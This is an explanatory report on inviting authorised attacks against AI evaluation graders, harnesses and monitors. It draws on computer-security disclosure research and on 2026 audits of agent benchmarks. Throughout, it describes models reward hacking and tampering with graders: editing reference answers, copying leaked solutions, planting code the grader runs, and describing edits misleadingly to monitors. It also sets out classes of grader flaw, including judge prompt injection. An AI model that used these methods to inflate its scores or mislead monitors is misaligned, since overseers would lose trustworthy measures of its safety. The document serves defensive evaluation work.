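# Inviting attacks on AI safety evaluation systems: graders, monitors and test harnesses

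## What does it mean to invite attacks on an evaluation system?

An AI evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives an AI model a task, examines what it did and scores it. Developers use the scores to decide whether a model is fit for release and whether its safeguards work. Customers use them to choose between products, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own evaluations. In early tests of language models, evaluators mostly asked a question and judged the answer. Many current tests are of *agents*, models that work through a job over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Testing an agent requires a good deal of software around the model.

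The software that runs an AI safety test can have flaws, and someone who finds one may be able to make the test report a false result. An *invited attack* is an authorised attempt to do this, so that the test's owner can fix the flaw. Companies have long invited attacks on their networks and products. Whether AI developers and outside evaluators should do the same with the systems that grade and monitor their models is a newer question, and the answer depends on how those systems work.

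### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a test gives a model a workbook listing 40 invoices, and the model must work out the tax due on each and enter it in column D. The test writer has put the correct amounts in column H, because that made the checking program easy to write, and the model can read and edit that column. Real tests contain less obvious forms of this mistake. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) mentions an automated auditor that attempted ten widely used agent benchmarks and got nearly full marks on nine of them without doing the work.

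A run starts from the *task*: the instructions, the files and the conditions for success. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its task and tools, runs it, and collects what it did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word for the prompts, tools, memory and retry logic around the model, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the test from end to end. In the spreadsheet test, the harness copies the workbook into a *sandbox*, a closed computer environment that keeps the model away from other systems, and gives the model a tool for reading and writing cells.

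The evaluator decides how closed the sandbox should be. Some tests need internet access to be realistic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring that the institute introduced after agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people.

The model then opens the workbook, reads some cells, perhaps writes a small program, fills in column D and stops. Evaluators usually run several trials because a model's behaviour varies from one to the next. The harness keeps a *transcript* of each trial, which includes the tool calls, outputs and reasoning. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the *outcome*, the state in which the model leaves its environment. A travel agent model may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the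 database holds a reservation.

The *grader* is the program, model or person that turns the work into a score. Programs are fast, cheap to run and consistent, but they tend to reject good answers in a form the programmer did not foresee. AI graders can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary and need to be checked against human ones. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and fairly expensive. The use of AI graders has grown faster than the evidence about their reliability. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 tools and resources for adversarial testing of AI and found that more than half of those that run tests use AI graders. The documentation contained no discussion of how reliable their scores were. In the spreadsheet test, the grader is a short program that compares column D with column H and counts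 the matches.

A *monitor* reviews how the model did the task. It is often another AI model that reads the evaluated model's actions or reasoning, during or after the run, and flags bad behaviour for a person to review. Finally, the harness adds up the results and the evaluator reports a score, such as 38 out of 40. *Evaluation infrastructure* means everything that produces this score: the tasks, harness, sandbox, grader and monitor.

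### Where the result depends on the model

At every one of these steps the evaluator relies on something that the model may be able to influence.

| Step | What the evaluator relies on | How it could fail in the spreadsheet test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The model cannot see the answers | Column H sits in the workbook |
| Harness | Each trial starts clean | A finished workbook remains from an earlier trial |
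| Sandbox | The model reaches only what the task needs | A web connection leads to a published copy of the answers |
| Actions | The model changes only what the task calls for | The model edits column H |
| Transcript | The record is complete and accurate | The model writes that it checked every tax rate when it checked none |
| Grader | The inputs are genuine | The program compares column D with an altered column H |
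| Monitor | The text under review is a fair account | The model's notes describe the edit to column H as a formatting fix |
| Reported score | The total comes from the grader alone | The harness reads the total from a cell that the model can overwrite |

Some of these failures are mundane. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by looking through the file history left by previous trials.

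A better sandbox would not fix most of them because, as Houlamy and colleagues point out, the known attacks on grading use access that the benchmark itself grants. Isolating the workbook more strictly would still leave column H inside it. The researchers also note that grading often means running what the agent made, so the agent's code can still act after the agent has stopped. If the agent has left a formula in the workbook that recalculates column H whenever someone opens the file, the grader triggers the tampering by opening it.

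*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) follows a run from setup to the release of the score and derives seven conditions for an honest result. Six are structural, and software inside the infrastructure can gather evidence on all of them. The agent must not see protected material or control anything that belongs to the grader, and its work must reach the grader only through the declared channel. The score must come from the grader, crashes and malformed results must count as failures, and nothing must leak from one run into the next. The seventh condition is that an accepted answer means what the test's author intended, and checking this takes judgment. For example, correct tax amounts look the same whether the model calculated them or found them on the web.

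Zheng and colleagues also distinguish between a flaw existing and a model using it. In one real task, one agent solved the problem honestly and another copied leaked answers, and both got full marks. So an invited attacker who forges a perfect score on the spreadsheet test proves that a wrong result is possible, but someone still has to go back through the transcripts to find out how many earlier results were wrong.

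A model can influence its evaluation even before the run begins. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it, but judged the risk not significant in that case. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about institutions, that the people who measure AI work under the same competitive pressures as the people who build it.

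### Reward hacking and reward tampering

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model that copies column H into column D is reward hacking. A model that overwrites column H to match whatever it put in column D is also reward hacking, specifically *reward tampering*, in which the model interferes with the grader, its inputs or its records.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), make a slightly different distinction in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They divide cheating into solution contamination, where a model obtains information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. They define cheating by the damage it does to the measurement, so an evaluator can apply the definition without deciding what, if anything, the model intended.

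Reading the answers and altering the grader require different fixes. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested both kinds of attack on machine-learning tasks, using scripts as the attacker. Locking the evaluator stopped all of the tampering but none of the test-data leaks, while denying access to the data stopped all of the leaks but none of the tampering. Likewise, making column H read-only doesn't stop the model from copying it.

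### Attacking the model and attacking the instrument

*Red-teaming* is adversarial testing in which people or other AI systems try to break a system to learn how well its defences hold. CSET compares it to a bank hiring a team to break into its own vault. The bank must first choose a *threat model*, a description of which attackers and weaknesses it is worried about, because a team that only picks locks will learn little about whether someone could persuade a clerk to open the door.

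Most AI red-teaming tests whether someone can make a model misbehave. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a typical contest, which offers $300,000 in prizes for ways of getting leading companies' models past their safeguards. An attack on the instrument tests whether someone can make the test report a wrong result. In the spreadsheet test, a person attacking the model might hide an instruction in one of the invoices and see whether the model obeys it. A person attacking the instrument would try to get 40 out of 40 for a column of wrong amounts.

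A successful attack on a grader also has wider implications than a successful attack on a single model, because it casts doubt on the scores of every model the grader has evaluated.

### Why the direction of the error matters

A grader can pass work that does not do the task (a *false pass*) or fail work that does (a *false fail*). Either error can change a score substantially. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but that it fell to about 6 without the successes that human reviewers found came from reward hacking. False fails can lower a score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer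 was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive harness.

Whether a false pass or a false fail does more harm depends on what a pass means. If the test measures a useful skill, a false pass is worse because it overstates the model's capability, and the customer gets a less capable model than the score indicated. If the test measures a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, a false fail is worse because a model that has the skill appears to lack it. In a test of a safeguard, a pass means that the safeguard held, so a false pass is worse because it makes a safeguard that does not work appear effective.

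Developers also use graders to train models, by strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score. A false pass does more harm in training than in an evaluation, where it makes one number wrong. A model that gets full marks in training for editing column H becomes more likely to edit the next answer column it meets.

Monitors make the same two kinds of error, but the consequences differ. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a miss makes the model look safer than it is and tends to stay hidden because people rarely reopen a run that the monitor didn't flag. An invitation should therefore specify which errors count. An exercise that pays only for false passes gives participants no reason to look for good work that the grader rejects.

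### What an invitation can cover

The organiser has to choose the attackers. Staff know the system best but share the assumptions that went into it. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), an outside safety lab attacked the monitor Anthropic uses to allow or block a coding agent's next action. Outsiders can also work alongside staff, as in the security sprint that OpenAI announced in November 2026 with researchers from the firm Cathedral. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer of payment to people who report flaws under published rules. Ticong's *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026) reports that OpenAI's top reward for an exceptional critical flaw is nearly $172,000. An open call to the general public can reach even more potential attackers.

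The attackers may also be AI agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes the company's strongest models attacking the containment around its own training and evaluation runs. An AI agent's safeguards can interfere with its attacks. When Houlamy and colleagues set Claude Opus 5.5 to attack the original graders of two public benchmarks, the model's safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts.

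Organizers also have to decide how much attackers may see. An attacker who sees only the results of the spreadsheet test can submit workbooks and watch the count go up or down. Documentation would reveal that the grader compares two columns, and the source code would show which two. Limiting access makes the exercise weaker and possibly unrealistic. Houlamy and colleagues assume that an agent may already know how its work will be graded, because published benchmark material can turn up in its training data. In that case, attacks by people who haven't seen the code may be poor evidence of what a model that has seen it could do.

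The organiser must also decide how much to publish, which can range from nothing, to a count of flaws by type, to every successful attack in full.

The case for openness is that outsiders find flaws the owner missed, and that a score nobody else can check is weak evidence. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, and that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

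The argument against inviting attacks is that a published attack gives instructions to people who want to inflate a score and to models trained on it. Fixing the flaw may take months or require a new test, and until then readers know how to exploit it.

An evaluator can open some parts of a system and close others, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. The grading design that Houlamy and colleagues propose needs to keep only two things secret, the hidden test data (such as the expected answers) and a random seed that the operator picks for each run. Everything else, including the grading code, may be public. For the spreadsheet test, that would mean moving column H to a machine the model cannot access and generating fresh invoices from the secret seed. The design offers no protection where the answers are already on the web or the checks are so weak that wrong work passes.

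## What does computer security practice show about inviting attacks?

A grader whose code is public, and whose only secrets are the expected answers and a random seed, follows a rule for military ciphers that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. A cipher had to stay secure even if the enemy stole the system, so its security had to depend on the key, which is small and easy to change. Armies could still keep their ciphers secret, but designers had to assume that the enemy knew the method.

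In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to computers and called it open design. Keys and passwords are easier to guard than a whole mechanism, and if protection depends only on them, any number of reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. The spreadsheet test breaks the rule because anyone who read its grader's code would know to look in column H.

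Open design is a rule for designers, but real systems contain mistakes, so an evaluator with an imperfect grader still has to decide whether to let strangers search it for flaws. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such searches help the owner or the attacker more.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Supporters of open-source software say that public code is safer because more people can find its flaws. Opponents reply that attackers can read it too. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), and again in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, that under standard assumptions the two effects cancel out.

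The argument rests on a model of how software becomes reliable. Testers find obvious bugs before obscure ones, so each further gain in reliability takes longer. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that a large program fails in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code, so doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. An attacker's chance of success falls from *K*/*t* to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the owner's testers also worked without the code, their *t* hours of testing were only as effective as *t*/λ hours with it. Replacing *t* with *t*/λ brings the attacker's chance back to *K*/*t*. If λ is 5, the attacker takes five times as long to find any given flaw, but the system has had only a fifth of the effective testing.

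Keeping code secret helps its owner when staff can use the code in testing and attackers cannot. Anderson expects this advantage to fade for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside users soon do far more testing than the staff did. A private grader has no outside users, so its owner may keep the advantage as long as the code stays hidden from the models being tested.

The result holds only if the system has many independent flaws, people find them at random, and the owner fixes each one at once. Anderson compares it to an economics theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. Governments have raised widely different sums from very similar auctions of radio spectrum, but the theorem is still useful because it directs attention to the conditions that failed.

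Software vendors can be slow to repair reported flaws. By one count that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time someone reported them. Finding one flaw can also lead to others like it. For some 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with specialised processors that few outsiders had studied. After the first published attacks in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. An evaluator that builds all its tests on one harness runs a similar risk, because a flaw in one test is a good clue to flaws in the others.

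Large numbers of rare flaws also favour the attacker. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one and will find it after about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is one in a thousand.

Other departures from the ideal are reasons to invite more people in. People test in different ways, so a program that seems very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time can show several bugs as soon as a second person tries it. Anderson also observes that evaluators paid by the vendor often miss flaws that hostile outsiders find once the product is on the market. A developer that relies on its own staff to check a grader therefore gets too little variety and too little hostility in its testing.

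It is doubtful how far the equivalence applies to graders. It holds for systems with enough flaws for statistics to work, but the grader in the spreadsheet test is a few lines long and has one disastrous flaw, which a single careful reader could find in minutes. A harness with thousands of lines of code is closer to the kind of system Anderson had in mind.

### Rescorla's case against looking

In a 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether looking for flaws reduces the harm from break-ins at all. Suppose a researcher is the first to discover a flaw in a widely used program. If she tells the vendor, the vendor announces the flaw along with a fix, and attackers then break into machines whose owners have not installed it. Call the harm from those break-ins *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If she keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it does no harm. If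 an attacker finds it, he exploits it privately until somebody notices, causing harm *C*<sub>priv</sub>, and the announcement and the break-ins that come after it follow anyway.

If *p* is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

Rescorla deliberately leaned towards disclosure here by assuming that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker.

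The value of *p* depends on how fast researchers are using up the stock of flaws. Somebody else will probably find any given flaw before long if the stock is small and shrinking, but probably not if it is practically endless. Rescorla looked for signs of shrinkage in ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by a US government agency. He found no reliable fall in the rate of discovery in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The rate did fall when he pooled all 1,391 usable flaws, with a half-life he put at about two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another. He thought even this exaggerated the decline, because a short study period contains few chances to catch old flaws.

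If the stock of flaws does not shrink, disclosure only does harm. If it shrinks slowly, most flaws will be found eventually, but Rescorla argued that a loss some years from now matters less than the same loss today. For disclosure to be worthwhile, discovery by an attacker would have to be 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher at a discount rate of 3% a year, and 52% more costly at a rate of 12%. He doubted that the gap was so large. He cited an estimate that private attacks leak within about a month. Much of the damage comes after that, on unpatched machines.

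So finding a flaw is worthwhile if others would have found it anyway, if users install the fix, and if the number of remaining flaws falls. Researchers have since collected better evidence on each condition.

### Does the stock of flaws shrink?

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter set out to answer Rescorla with better data. ICAT's lists of affected versions often omit old ones, which makes flaws look younger than they are. Ozment and Schechter dated each flaw from the code itself, using the version history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. Of the flaws already present in the first version they studied, people reported 58 in the first half of a seven-and-a-half-year period and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model fitted to the reports, they estimated that about two thirds of these original flaws had been found.

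The decline was slow, and half of the reported flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of effort, so some of the decline may only reflect fewer people looking for flaws. In a longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine. They concluded that both became more secure, although the projects' current developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* covers a wider range of projects and reports no consistent rise or fall in security bugs, but strong trends in both directions in individual projects.

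Rescorla's null result therefore looks partly like a product of his data, but his pessimism had some basis. The stock of vulnerabilities seems to shrink over years, in old code that people keep examining. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code had not changed since the start of the study, so repairs could stay useful for a long time. A repair to an AI test that its owner retires after a year is useful for much less time. Harnesses and sandboxes can stay in use longer than the tests that run on them, so searching them for flaws should be more worthwhile.

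### Would others have found the same flaws?

Rescorla assumes in his model that people find flaws in random order. A member of a cryptography mailing list objected in June 2004 that in his experience the opposite was true, and Rescorla (2004) conceded that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, became a famous example of such rediscovery in 2014. It had gone unnoticed for about two years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

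Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured how often this happens. They collected 2,679 records of mostly high-severity flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and found that two or more parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. In the same year, Ablon and Bogart found a much lower rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report. They checked how many flaws in a private collection of some 200 had since become public through somebody else's work. About 5.7% had done so within a year.

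Herr and colleagues also collect several older or less formal estimates. Ozment found in 2005 that Microsoft credited more than one discoverer for just under 8% of flaws. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, put the rate for Chrome at 4.6%. A simulation by the bounty company HackerOne and academic researchers gave 9% for immature software and under 1% for well-hardened software. Bugcrowd, another bounty company, reported 16.9% for its most severe class of flaw and 28.1% for the next most severe.

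Suppose an evaluator finds 20 flaws in its infrastructure and tells nobody. The table shows how many of them others would find at each rate. The last four rows have no fixed time limit, so they are only rough estimates for a year.

| Estimate | Rate | Flaws found by others, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, private collection | 5.7% | 1.1 |
| Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL | 3.5% | 0.7 |
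| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 2.2 |
| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | 14.0% | 2.8 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 4.4 |
| Finifter and colleagues, Chrome | 4.6% | 0.9 |
| Ozment, Microsoft | just under 8% | 1.6 |
| HackerOne simulation, hardened and immature software | under 1% and 9% | under 0.2 and 1.8 |
| Bugcrowd, top two classes of severity | 16.9% and 28.1% | 3.4 and 5.6 |

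Rescorla's own pooled curve implies a rate of about 22% a year, or 4.4 of the 20, which happens to match the Android figure. Rescorla thought this rate was too high.

The gap between the two 2017 studies is even wider over short periods. Herr and colleagues report three-month rediscovery rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, while CyberScoop gives RAND's 90-day figure as 0.87%. The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. The RAND collection resembled what a capable government might keep for its own use, and such flaws are probably harder to find than those in the average bug report. Ablon and Bogart could also see only the rediscoveries that became public. Herr and colleagues counted reports made before a patch came out, so they missed later reports and discoveries that were kept secret. They also acknowledge some overcounting, because some people use several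 aliases to claim a bounty more than once.

The higher rates seem to be the better guide for graders. Most evaluation software is young, and many of its known flaws are shallow. Anyone with a tool like the automated auditor that Houlamy and colleagues mention would probably find many of them. Every model that takes the test could also discover them. Even the lowest rates should not reassure an evaluator much, because one flaw is enough to produce a false result. If the 20 flaws are independent, the RAND rate still gives a 69% chance that somebody else finds at least one of them within a year.

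### What happens after disclosure

Even a high rate of rediscovery does not by itself satisfy Rescorla's inequality. For disclosure to be worthwhile, private exploitation would have to do about 3.6 times as much damage as public exploitation if the rediscovery rate is 21.9% a year, and more than 16 times as much if it is 5.7%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much damage attackers do after an announcement.

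*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used Symantec data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These private attacks lasted 312 days on average, about ten times the month that Rescorla had assumed. Once the flaws were public, the number of attacks increased by as much as 100,000-fold. The long private attacks suggest that keeping flaws secret does more harm than Rescorla thought, but the increase after disclosure suggests that disclosing them does too. Counting attacks does not show which harm is greater, because ten months of quiet access to a few chosen targets may do more damage than a great many clumsy attempts on everybody else.

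Most of the later attacks depend on machines that remain unpatched. Rescorla accepted that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive, and that his calculation might give a different result if a vendor could repair a flaw without revealing it. An evaluator that runs a grader on its own servers has the only copy, so it can repair a flaw privately in an afternoon and announce it afterwards. A public benchmark is closer to the software that Rescorla studied, since hundreds of people may have downloaded it and some will keep using the old version.

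Owners don't always use the notice period to fix the flaw. Anderson recalls a vendor that spent all of it arguing internally about which department was to blame, and others that told customers the published attacks were "not important". He thought the threat of eventual publication gave vendors a reason to act.

The case for disclosure is also stronger for evaluations than for ordinary software, because patching a grader doesn't correct the scores it has already produced. Anyone still relying on those scores needs to know about the flaw, even if no one would ever have found it again, whereas users of a patched browser have little reason to care. Rescorla's inequality has no term for this benefit of disclosure.

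### What bounties buy

Finifter and colleagues compared the bounty programmes for Chrome and Firefox over about three years. Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 bounties (nearly $1,200 each), and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 for 190 (about $3,000 each). Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost about as much as one additional security engineer, who would have been unlikely to find nearly as many flaws. These sums exclude the cost of staff to check the reports, including duplicates and mistaken ones.

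The price per flaw can mislead, because some flaws are worth much more than others. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) values a report partly by the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts did. By that measure, its data on Chromium and Firefox show clear benefits from discovery and patching. A bounty program has little value if it mostly attracts reports of flaws the staff would soon have fixed anyway, even if each report is cheap.

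*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, so a programme that wanted more had to attract more researchers. This fits Anderson's point that a second tester finds bugs the first one missed. Researchers also had good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs had not yet been found. A standing bounty on a grader may therefore bring a burst of reports followed by very few, and the drop could be due as much to researchers leaving as to the grader having fewer flaws left to find.

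AI developers now run their own bounties, but the browser figures may not apply to graders. Many people know how to attack Chrome and Firefox, while far fewer have experience attacking an evaluation harness, and some of those who know the most work for the owner's competitors.

### Two public attacks on voting systems

A voting system is more like a grader than a browser is, because it takes inputs from untrusted people and certifies a result. A successful attack makes it certify the wrong result. Election authorities have twice invited the public to attack a voting system shortly before they planned to use it.

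Washington, D.C. planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website in the November 2010 general election. In late September the city opened the system for a mock election and invited anyone to try to break it. The source code was already public. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how a team of four from the University of Michigan gained almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours. They replaced every vote and could see how nearly every voter had voted.

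The team read the code, found a small mistake in how the server handled files that voters uploaded, and used it to break in. They also found a document with login details for the real voters in the coming election, which staff had left on the test server. Officials took nearly two business days to notice the attack, and they noticed only because the team had set the site to play the University of Michigan's fight song after each vote.

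All of this happened on the system that the city had asked people to attack, so nobody could dismiss the finding as out of bounds. In two days, four people had exposed flaws that the city's own preparations had not. The city dropped online return and used the website only to send out blank ballots, which voters printed and sent back by other means. The result is strong evidence that the server was insecure. But the server was an easy target, so the result is weaker evidence that a short public trial would find the flaws in a better one.

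Switzerland's test was much larger and had stricter rules. Swiss Post, the national postal company, ran an official intrusion test of its new online voting system from 25 February to 24 March 2019, with rewards of up to 50,000 francs for manipulating votes without detection. About 3,200 people from 137 countries signed up. They submitted 173 findings. Swiss Post accepted 16, all in the lowest severity category. Nobody got into the electronic ballot box. The rules excluded some methods that a real attacker might use, such as tricking staff or flooding the servers with traffic.

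People who read the code instead found the decisive flaws. Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish the code, and the company did so in early February, on terms that several researchers refused to accept. The system's servers shuffled the votes to protect secrecy, and the system produced a mathematical proof that nobody had altered the votes during the shuffle. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that someone who controlled the shuffling could change votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. Two other researchers found the same flaw independently, so keeping quiet about it would have gained very little in this case.

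In evaluation terms, this was a false pass in the component meant to show that the result was honest. An outsider attacking the live website could hardly have demonstrated it, because the attack needed inside control of the servers. Swiss Post pointed this out in its defence, but the proof was meant to let people trust the result without trusting whoever ran the servers. The company also admitted that someone had identified the error in 2017 and that its supplier, Scytl, had not fully corrected it.

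Within two weeks the researchers reported further errors, one of which affected the version that four cantons were already using in real votes. Swiss Post withdrew that version before the national vote in May 2019 and abandoned the old system that summer. It then developed a replacement, published the code on more open terms and set up a permanent bounty. Three cantons began using the new system in June 2023.

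## What did researchers find when they attacked public benchmarks?

The researchers who found the decisive flaws in the Swiss voting system had read its published code. Most AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models, also have public code, so anybody can attack them without an invitation. Several research groups did so in 2026. They found many ways to get a false score, but it is less clear how many published scores are false.

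### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026 Hao Wang, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, and four colleagues published an audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks. Their attacking agent solved none of the tasks, but Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general-purpose assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of working in desktop software). The agent exploited the harness, so fresh questions alone would not have stopped it, though they would address the more common suspicion that models saw the answers in training.

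A month later, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented BenchJack, the automated auditor that Houlamy and colleagues mention. BenchJack directs a coding agent through a three-stage audit. The agent first reads the benchmark's code, works out how it calculates a score, and maps every point where something the tested model controls reaches the grader. It then searches for known kinds of flaw and lists each suspected one with its location, its severity and the tasks it affects. Finally, it writes an attack, runs it, and revises it until the score stops rising. The researchers targeted the score because anyone can check it, whereas a claimed flaw is hard to verify.

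Wang and colleagues limit an attack to what a model could see and do in a normal run, because an attacker who could edit the grader beforehand could get any score and prove nothing. The attack must start the benchmark the official way, with an ordinary agent and unmodified code, and cannot rely on a setup mistake by the operator. For example, an attack on the spreadsheet test could edit column H but not replace the program that compares the columns.

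The attacks did not always keep to this rule. A script often took the model's place and sent the replies that a cheating model might send. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, the script also replaced the AI grader and approved its own work, which no model could do in a normal run. The rule also doesn't limit what an attack's author knows. BenchJack had read the whole benchmark, but a model taking the test may have no information about the grader unless it learned about the grader from published code in its training data, as Houlamy and colleagues assume.

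### Eight kinds of design mistake

Wang and colleagues drew up eight classes of flaw from earlier incidents of reward hacking, several of which concern the boundary between the agent and the grader. In an *isolation failure*, the two share an environment, so anything the agent leaves behind can affect the grading. A grader that *trusts untrusted output* takes its result from a file or log that the agent could have written. The spreadsheet test makes this mistake when it reads the correct amounts from a column the model can edit. Both flaws tend to affect every task at once, because an attacker can exploit them without understanding any particular task.

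*Remote code execution* is the most severe class. Here the grader runs text supplied by the agent as part of its own program, so the agent can do anything the grader can, including changing the scores of other tasks. *Excessive permissions* give the agent powers the task does not need, such as administrator rights or open internet access. They seldom ruin a benchmark by themselves, but they make other flaws worse. In AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, BenchJack's attack changed only the scores, but excessive permissions combined with code execution would have given the agent control of the machine running the test.

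Column H is an example of *answers shipped with the test*, where the agent can find the reference solution in its files or on a public website, so the score measures copying.

The remaining classes concern how a grader reads an answer. With *weak string matching*, a program only checks whether the expected words appear somewhere in the answer, so it can pass an answer that also contains wrong words. *Evaluation logic gaps* let the scoring program give credit without checking the work, for example by not counting a crash as a failure. *Judge prompt injection* affects AI graders. If the benchmark combines the agent's answer and the grader's instructions without separating them, the grader may mistake part of the answer for an instruction.

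The table shows how many tasks each attack passed and which flaws mattered most.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks falsely passed | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 100% | Untrusted output |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software | 100% | Isolation, untrusted output |
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 100% | Isolation, untrusted output |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | Isolation |
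| OSWorld | Desktop software | 100% | Untrusted output |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 100% | Shipped answers, weak matching |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 99% | Shipped answers, logic gaps |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 99% | Code execution |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | Isolation |
| AgentBench | Mixed agent tasks | 33% | Code execution |

Judge prompt injection does not appear in the last column, but this is weak evidence that AI graders are safe, because WebArena was the only one of the ten benchmarks that used one. In CSET's survey, by contrast, more than half of the testing tools that run tests rely on AI graders.

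BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws. That count is less reliable than the scores, because an AI agent compiled the list and the attacks confirmed only the flaws they used. Most of the flaws affected either one task or all of them, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to ruin a benchmark. The attack's score on OSWorld rose from 73% in April to 100% in May, so a low score may mean either that the benchmark is sound or that the attacker hasn't finished.

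For benchmark authors, Wang and colleagues turned the classes into an *Agent-Eval Checklist* of 30 yes-or-no items. The first 28 cover isolation (six), handling of the agent's output (four), AI graders (five), answer matching (five), scoring logic (three) and permissions (five). The last two call for adversarial testing. One is to read the scoring code and ask, for each input, what would happen if the agent controlled it, and the other is to attack the whole pipeline from setup to score. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that gives an empty answer to every task, since any score above zero reveals a flaw. The researchers acknowledge that their classes may not cover new kinds of evaluation.

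### How much the attacker matters

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report a larger audit in which the attackers could not read the grading code. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told them to look for shortcuts. The models passed 4,848 times, and an AI judge classified 3,632 of those passes as attacks and the other quarter as honest solutions. The attacks succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers checked the first 49 of these 409 tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

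Many of these graders checked too little. One task asked for a script that would use diagnostic data to work out what was wrong with failing disks, but the grader accepted a script that based its answers on the names of the test files. Another task had three unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one would not have fixed the other two.

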